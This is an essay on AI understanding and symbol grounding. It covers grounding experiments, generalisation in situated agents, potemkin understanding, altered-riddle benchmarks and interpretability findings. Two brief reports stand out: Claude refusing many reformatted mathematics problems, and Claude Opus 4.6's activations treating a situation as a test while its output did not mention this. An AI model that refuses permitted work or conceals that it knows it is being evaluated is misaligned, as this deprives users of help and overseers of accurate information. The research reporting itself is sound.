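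Wu and colleagues call the result symbol grounding, but the scene in this experiment consists of words, so the links connect words to other words. They also trained networks on photographs and conversations about them, and made the mismatched scenes by having a program paint over the relevant object. The gain was smaller but the pattern was the same, and switching off the corresponding heads again lowered the probability the network gave to the right word. This is good evidence that the network uses what is in the picture to choose its words. It doesn't establish whether the states involved are about books or about patterns in images, and the network never acted on anything.

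### Moving and being moved

The networks that learned from head-camera video were trained on what the children saw, but only the children had turned their heads and picked up the toys. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether such active movement matters. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs into a lighted carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten in each pair walked, and its movements carried the other around so that both saw much the same things. They then placed each kitten on a visual cliff, which has a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked told the two sides apart, but those that had only ridden showed no sign of doing so.

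In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested kittens that had used one eye while walking and the other while riding. The same kitten passed the test with the first eye and failed it with the second, which ruled out the possibility that the passive kittens could see the drop but had become reluctant to walk. Similarly, human adults wearing prisms that shifted everything to one side learned to correct for the shift if they walked around, but not if they sat in a wheelchair, whether someone pushed them or they steered it themselves.

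Other researchers had trouble repeating these results. Some found that people wearing prisms adapted just as well when somebody else moved them, or when they didn't move at all. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues kept kittens from walking but gave them toy cars to watch, and these kittens learned to tell the shallow side from the deep one. The passive kittens in the carousel may have failed because they had no reason to pay attention. But Walk's kittens could move their heads to follow the cars, so they were not wholly passive.

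The kitten experiments therefore show that an animal's own movement helps it learn to use what it sees, perhaps by directing its attention, but they don't show that walking is necessary. The active and passive kittens differed in a skill, and this doesn't settle whether the passive kittens had a state about depth. Someone who thinks that a state gets its content from guiding successful action might say they had none, but the results would be the same if they had one and had not yet learned to connect it to their paws.

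With artificial agents, researchers can change one condition at a time. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents for following instructions such as "put the picture frame on the bed". During training, the agents learned to lift ten objects and to put three of them on the bed. The researchers then tested whether the agents could put the other seven there when told to.

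Hill and colleagues trained some agents in a simulated three-dimensional room, which the agents saw from their own position, and others on the same task in a flat grid seen from above. Both groups did almost perfectly in training, but on the test the agents in the room succeeded 63 percent of the time and those on the grid only 40 percent. When the researchers gave agents on the grid a smaller view that moved with them, the success rate rose to 60 percent, so the viewpoint apparently mattered much more than the realism of the room.

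All these agents acted and learned from the results, but the experiment shows that it also matters how an agent's actions affect what it senses. In a view centred on the agent, an object just to its left looks the same wherever the two of them are, while in a view from above it looks different in each place. With the agent-centred view, what the agent learns in one corner therefore applies in another.

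Hill and colleagues measured how well agents performed on combinations of words they had never followed before. Success on these suggests somewhat richer knowledge of "put" than a fixed set of responses would require. But having its own viewpoint did not guarantee that an agent would generalise, because the variety of its experience also mattered. When agents in the three-dimensional room had learned instructions such as "find something that is not a box" with only six objects, they succeeded 40 percent of the time with new objects, which was worse than chance. When they had learned with 100 objects, they succeeded 78 percent of the time.

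### Learning from one's own attempts

The last ingredient is learning from results, and Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, compared it directly with learning from examples. They used Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both pictures and text, and showed it towers of two to four blocks from a physics simulator. In one task, the top block was off centre and the model had to say how far to move it. Two copies of the model learned this in different ways:

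- One learned by trial and error. It gave 16 answers for each picture, and a program rewarded each according to how close it brought the block to the centre and whether the tower stood.
- The other saw the best answer for each picture and learned to reproduce it.

Both copies learned to do the task almost perfectly, scoring 19.999 and 20 out of 20. Then the researchers moved the block to the floor beside the tower and again asked how far sideways it should go. This requires the same calculation over a larger distance, yet both copies scored slightly below zero. Copies that had learned to judge whether towers were stable did little better than guessing on photographs of real wooden blocks. Those that learned by trial and error were correct 60 percent of the time and those that learned from examples 59 percent, while people did better than either.

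Before this training, simple probes could already read the tower's stability and the position of the top block from the model's activations. This is partly because a few pixels along the middle of the image are enough to reveal the answer. But even if the activations contained this information, neither kind of training taught the model to use it in new tasks.

These results count against the idea that trial and error automatically gives a model a general grasp of physics. They are weaker evidence about interaction in the full sense, because the model made one move per picture and never saw what happened next. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also tried showing the model two earlier moves and their results before it made its own. It still failed to generalise, but it had not chosen those earlier moves. The team also trained only small add-ons to fairly small models. Trial and error did have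 one advantage, in that a model that learned two tasks one after the other this way could still do both, while one that learned from examples got much worse at the first. Another team, led by Tianzhe Chu, had found in 2025 that trial and error generalised better than learning from examples in arithmetic and simple navigation.

The block experiment is also a useful case for the selection account. The correct answers depended on where the block was, so a state that tracked the block would have helped both the copy that learned by trial and error and the copy that learned to match answers. Like a list of legal moves in Othello, the examples could not misdescribe the situation. On this account, both copies could have had states about towers, and the content of those states need not have differed, which fits the copies' nearly identical performance.

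The selection account allows for a difference in content between robots that learn from their own attempts and systems that copy text or recordings, but that difference follows from the theory, not from an experiment. A higher success rate could not confirm it, because a robot might succeed more often just because it has had more practice.

### How much of this text already contains

Coelho Mollo and Millière write that text "bears the world's imprint", so a model that learns from text already learns from other people's interaction with the world. The evidence supports this view on many points. Blind people and GPT-4 can both estimate how colourful a fairy-tale book is. In Xu and colleagues' study, language models matched people on most of the general ratings. In Frank and colleagues' study, speech alone was a better guide than images to which nouns people consider related.

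Text also reports the results of deliberate actions. A repair manual that explains what happens when someone cuts a dock's cable records an intervention, not just a correlation. Most people know that mains electricity can kill, even though few have tested it themselves. Ma and Narayanan's claim that understanding causation requires interaction is therefore too strong if it means that every learner must do the interacting.

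Text is an uneven record because people rarely write down what they find obvious, such as that bears are larger than cows, or what is hard to describe, such as how their torso moves when they pick a flower. Learning from text also takes a great deal of it. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 learned from the equivalent of 20,000 years of human reading. Children need far less language. Being able to see and touch things may help them, but Frank and colleagues' results suggest that sight may not explain the whole difference.

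A second limit of text is that it contains only the results of what other people chose to try, at other times and places. Perhaps nobody has tried the thing an agent needs to know about now. Ma and Narayanan point out that language models do better when they can use tools and see the results. This is partly because a program's error message gives the model information about that program that no book contains. Here interaction improves performance by giving the model new knowledge of its own situation.

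A warehouse robot could learn from a written report that the blue lamp on a forklift is not a dock, without driving to the lamp to find out. To use the report to avoid the lamp, it would have to connect the words to the light in front of its camera. A language model with no camera could answer questions about the same report, but it would have no light in view to connect the words to.

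## Which tests separate understanding from labelling?

A robot might stay away from the forklift after reading the report because it understood the report, or because its engineers foresaw this case and gave it a rule for any report containing the words "forklift" and "lamp". An onlooker would see the same behaviour either way. To tell which, a tester has to find situations in which understanding and the rule would produce different behaviour, or look inside the robot.

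### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance (what a system does on a particular occasion) from competence (the underlying ability that may or may not explain the performance). Millière and Buckner treat performance as evidence of competence, though later findings can overturn that evidence.

A system can answer a test question correctly without understanding it. The question may have been in a language model's training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about logical fallacies, which a model can answer by retrieval if its training text contained the definition in similar words. A system can also rely on a pattern that happens to accompany the right answers. A robot that follows blue lights scores as well as one that looks for power, as long as every blue light in the warehouse is on a working dock.

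Failures can be misleading too. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reports that Claude refused many mathematics problems that the researchers had put into an unusual form. A refusal lowers the score but doesn't show that the model couldn't do the mathematics.

### Defining a concept and using it

A functional test checks whether a system can draw consequences from a concept and apply it to new cases. Millière and Buckner describe a well-controlled example from grammar. Researchers trained language models only on text in which each verb stood next to its subject. The models still chose the right form of the verb when many words separated it from its subject, so they had learned more than which neighbouring words go together.

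Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a short exam is a good test of a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write bad haikus. We can therefore be fairly confident that someone who defines a haiku correctly can also recognise one.

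They state this formally. An interpretation f of a concept says, for each relevant string of text x, whether x is a valid use of the concept. The correct interpretation is f*. A set of questions S is a keystone if any person who answers all of S correctly must have the correct interpretation. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of Russian legend, when

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

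Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as the keystones. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, it then made errors at these rates:

- It was wrong about 28 percent of the time when it judged whether something was an example of the concept. Guessing would have been wrong half the time.
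- It was wrong 40 percent of the time when it had to produce an example that met certain conditions.
- It was also wrong 40 percent of the time when it had to edit something so that it became an example or stopped being one.

In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not fit it and then correctly said that they did not rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they support this with selected examples. They did not give the tasks to people, which is an important gap because many economics students can define a Nash equilibrium and still fail to find one. The models they tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also several generations old, so the error rates are a poor guide to current models. The argument about exams doesn't depend on the error rates, however. If a model can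 misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding from the model than from a person.

### Changing familiar problems

Another way to rule out retrieval is to change a problem that the model has probably seen. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains why two kinds of change are useful. If a small edit to the wording changes the correct answer, a system that has memorised the problem will tend to give the old answer. If the problem is paraphrased, the same system may no longer find the answer. A system that works the problem out should change its answer only when the correct answer changes.

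Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, made changes of the first kind to 30 well-known riddles. In one riddle, something lives when you feed it and dies when you give it water, and the answer is fire. In the altered version it thrives when you give it water, so the answer can't be fire. They tested 100 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

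| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models, average accuracy | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People, average accuracy | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8 percent of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. Memorisation seems to be part of the reason. Given the first 40 percent of an original riddle, some models could reproduce the rest almost word for word. Models were more accurate on riddles they had memorised and less accurate on altered versions of them.

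Some of the altered riddles are strange questions, though. One describes a boat full of people with more than one person on board, and asks how this is possible. Since there is nothing to explain, a reader might reasonably suspect a trick or a misprint. Fascendini and colleagues also tested the models without extended reasoning, so the models did not work through each problem at length before answering. The results varied a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91 percent of all the riddles right and switched to a literal reading of most of the altered ones, so the mistake is not inevitable for language models.

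*BrainBench* (2026) includes puzzles that depend on an unstated physical fact. For example, someone who wants to wash their car has to drive to the car wash, even if it is close enough to walk to. Models answered such puzzles correctly 40 percent of the time on average. *BrainBench* attributes this to a failure to use knowledge the models have, since they know that a car must be at the car wash to be washed. This resembles the gap between defining a concept and using it. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* found that the leading models mostly stayed accurate on mathematics problems in an altered form, apart from Claude's refusals, while models with publicly available weights did worse. Those weaker models also became less accurate on an ordinary problem when they had to solve several others first, which suggests that some of their errors come from a crowded context rather than a poor grasp of the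 mathematics.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that nobody had proved before, and wrote many of the proofs in a form that a computer can check. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps, so a fluent argument with a gap fails. The systems could not have retrieved these proofs from their training data, although they could combine techniques from that data, as mathematicians combine techniques they have learned.

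A proof checker verifies the proof, not the process that produced it. In principle, a program that tried every possible string of symbols would eventually produce a valid proof, much as Blockhead passes a test of conversation. But there are far too many strings for this to work with a long proof, so a system that finds one must be good at choosing steps that lead toward a proof, and a mere labeller lacks this skill in drawing consequences.

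Mathematics also deals with objects that nobody can see or touch, such as prime numbers, and a definition settles what counts as prime. Harnad could reply that people first ground number words by counting things, but if a system can already prove new theorems about primes, it is hard to say what it would learn about them from a camera. By contrast, much of what follows from something being a car wash concerns where cars are and how they move. The proofs and the puzzles come from different systems, but together they suggest that a system may understand one subject well and another badly, at least if understanding a word means having enough of its inferential role.

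### Tests that need a conversation

Brandom could say that a long enough conversation would expose a system that doesn't understand. In an interactional test, the tester changes something during the exchange and watches how the system responds. Four abilities seem especially relevant.

**Keeping to a new name.** Lederman and Mahowald's imagined model, which named the tower it had drawn "Brindle", would have to keep using that name for the tower. In a related experiment, *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the people and things in documents with invented ones and asked nine models questions about the documents. All nine did significantly worse when the replacements changed the correct answers, but only three did when the answers stayed the same. The models' earlier knowledge therefore seems to have interfered with their use of what they had just read. Most of the drops reported for particular kinds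 of question were modest, however. On arithmetic questions, for example, six models had significant drops of 4.7 to 7.2 percent.

**Repairing a misunderstanding.** Steels's robots repair misunderstandings in a simple way, by weakening the link between a word and a category after a failed round. In conversation, a speaker also has to work out what was misunderstood. If a worker asks the warehouse robot for a charger and then complains that it has led her to a dock, the robot should realise that she meant a phone charger.

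One test is whether a system withdraws a refuted claim and gives up the plans it based on that claim. Sambrotta grants that language models retract statements when prompted to. But a system that gives way to every objection isn't responding to reasons, so a good test must include bad objections as well as good ones. Mancoridis and colleagues took a similar precaution when they had models grade their own answers. In case a model approved everything, they had it make some answers slightly wrong on purpose. About 31 percent of the time, the models' grades didn't match whether they had meant the answer to be right or wrong, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a simpler test, a model produced either an example of a concept or something that was not an example, and later judged which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 percent of the time and o3-mini less than 2 percent.

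One test is whether an agent acts correctly on a word in a new setting. Hill and colleagues told their agents to put objects on a bed when the agents had learned only to lift those objects. Success here is better evidence that the agents understand "put" than success with objects they had already practised putting, although the room was of the same kind as in training.

Conversations are harder to mark than exams, and the official answer is sometimes wrong. *MemFail* (2026) tests whether models make use of what someone told them earlier. In one case, the original information is that Marek gives his wooden coin only to people who have been his friends for at least seven years. A user who has known him for eight years asks whether he will give her the coin. The model answers that he probably will but that this isn't guaranteed, and *MemFail* counts this as a failure of reasoning because the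 official answer is yes. The model's answer is better, because "only" makes seven years of friendship a requirement but doesn't guarantee the coin. The notes the model had retrieved also said that Marek was "usually" ready to give the coin after seven years.

### Three levels of understanding inside a network

Even a careful conversation doesn't show how the system produced its answers. In a mechanistic test, researchers use probes and interventions to look for the internal causes. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose a way to interpret the results. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels of understanding.

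Understanding a concept involves connecting the many ways one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages, in indirect descriptions and in pictures. It was most active only for inputs about that bridge. When the researchers set its activation to ten times the usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

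State-of-the-world understanding connects things that are related in fact, such as Michael Jordan and basketball, and can keep up with changes. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is Othello-GPT, which updates its internal representation of the board after every move.

Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with a rule that generates them. The clearest case is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a loop of 113 numbers, the way hours add up on a clock. There, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. At first the network memorised the sums it had seen and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the new sums right.

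Inside, the network had learned to treat numbers as angles. To add a and b, it turns through one angle and then the other, which wraps round the loop automatically. It then scores each possible answer c roughly as

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where the sum runs over five whole numbers k. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single slow wave (k = 1) gives almost as high a score to 12 and 14 as to 13. A faster wave separates 13 from its neighbours but has other peaks elsewhere. Added together, the five waves agree only at 13. The researchers confirmed the explanation by disabling this mechanism and, separately, everything else, at different points in training. The network had formed the mechanism while it still relied on memory, and its accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect as the memorised answers faded. A penalty on large weights had made memorising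 expensive.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that this network meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding. That seems too generous. A clock also adds hours by turning through angles, and it gets every sum right without having memorised any. Unlike the clock, the network discovered its method from examples, but that is a fact about how it learned. The network can't use a sum to count anything or notice that an answer is absurd. The experiment does show that the network no longer depends on memorised answers.

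### What interpretability can deliver now

Large models rarely contain one clean mechanism for each task. Beckmann and Queloz describe them as a "motley mix" in which good and bad mechanisms run side by side. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is near 92 while another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. Researchers have also found a mechanism that follows the logical form of an argument correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the subject matter can outweigh it. A model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if its premises are absurd.

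This limits what a mechanistic test can show. It may find a good mechanism that the model won't rely on next time, or a shortcut in a model that also has something better. For example, a model could keep to a new name by using an induction head, a mechanism in many models that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever followed it. Induction heads work even on random strings, so the model could repeat the name in the right place without connecting it to anything else.

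Researchers also cannot list every mechanism in a large model. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to do so by breaking networks into understandable parts. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now gives priority to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models do at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning reveals less. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described Google DeepMind's similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

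Newer tools translate a model's activations into words. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) presents an improved method for identifying the concepts a model represents partway through a calculation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in a short text and another to reconstruct the activation from that text. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

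Such descriptions are useful clues, but the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. The descriptions also can't settle what a state is about. Suppose the tool described C as "charger", but the charger and a blue light had always appeared together. The second copy might then reconstruct C just as well from "blue light".

### Two robots

Suppose the company now has two robots. Both print "charger" at the same docks and drive there when their batteries are low. In the first, C is connected only to the printer and the wheels. In the second, it is also connected to states for power, cables, places and other robots' reports. After months of ordinary work, their records are identical.

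A functional test would quickly distinguish the two robots. Suppose someone cuts the power to the whole warehouse and tells both robots. The first keeps driving to charging docks, while the second saves its battery. One test isn't enough, because an engineer could have given the first robot a rule for power cuts. The tester should vary the problem in ways the engineer probably didn't foresee, for instance by reporting that only the docks on the north wall have power and then moving one of those docks.

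One test in conversation is for the staff to announce that docks are now called "XQ7". The first robot might pass, because replacing one printed word with another is easy. It would do worse if a colleague pointed out that a dock it had reported was dead. The second robot would then withdraw its report and cancel a trip that depended on it. If the colleague said only that she disliked the dock, the second robot would keep its report.

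Finally, an engineer changes the second robot's state for power but not its state for blue light. The robot still reports a blue light but no longer expects to recharge there, and it chooses another dock. She can't do this to the first robot, which has no separate state for power. The result confirms that the second robot's good answers came from the connections the other tests had suggested. She needed those tests to know which connections to look for.

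The second robot might still use the first robot's shortcut from blue lights to docks when it is short of time. A single trip to the forklift would therefore not show that it lacked understanding, just as a person who reaches for a light switch during a power cut still understands electricity.

### What each position would accept

The two robots differ in ways that people on most sides of the debate can recognise, but the sides disagree about which tests matter and what those tests are evidence of.

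| Position | Functional tests | Interactional tests | Mechanistic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program understands | No | No | No, unless they revealed the right causal powers |
| Meaning through sensing and acting | Yes, if the system also deals with the things themselves | Yes, on the same condition | Helpful, but not a substitute for the abilities |
| History of selection | Indirect evidence of content | Evidence of content if the results shape the system's states | Evidence of content, together with the training history |
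| Relations among states | Yes, as evidence of conceptual role | Yes, as further evidence of role | Yes, if the system uses the relations |
| Giving and answering to reasons | Part of what understanding requires | The most important evidence | Not needed |
| Inherited reference | Not needed for reference | Relevant to whether the system uses a word as others do | Not needed for reference |
| Ascribed beliefs | Evidence of belief | Evidence of belief | Not needed, unless cases like Blockhead force a change |

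Teleosemantics and the two views in the last rows are mainly theories of content, reference or belief, so their supporters can accept all the evidence about the second robot and still ask whether it understands. For Brandom, the second robot's behaviour in conversation counts for more than its wiring. He would want to see it do the same on many other subjects, because the parrot in his example also reports one thing correctly.

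No test in the table would satisfy Searle. Better answers in an exam or a conversation wouldn't change his mind, because the man in the room already gives perfect ones. Mechanistic tests wouldn't either. If the man were doing a network's arithmetic on paper, an engineer could find the numbers that make up C and change them. His answers would then change as she predicted, but he would still understand no Chinese. She would have learned more about the program, but Searle claims that no program is enough for understanding.

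Nobody can test for the unspecified causal powers that Searle requires for understanding, even in other people, whom we judge to understand from what they say and do. Searle replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. The distinction is fair, but it means his view gives an engineer no reason to expect the two robots to behave differently.
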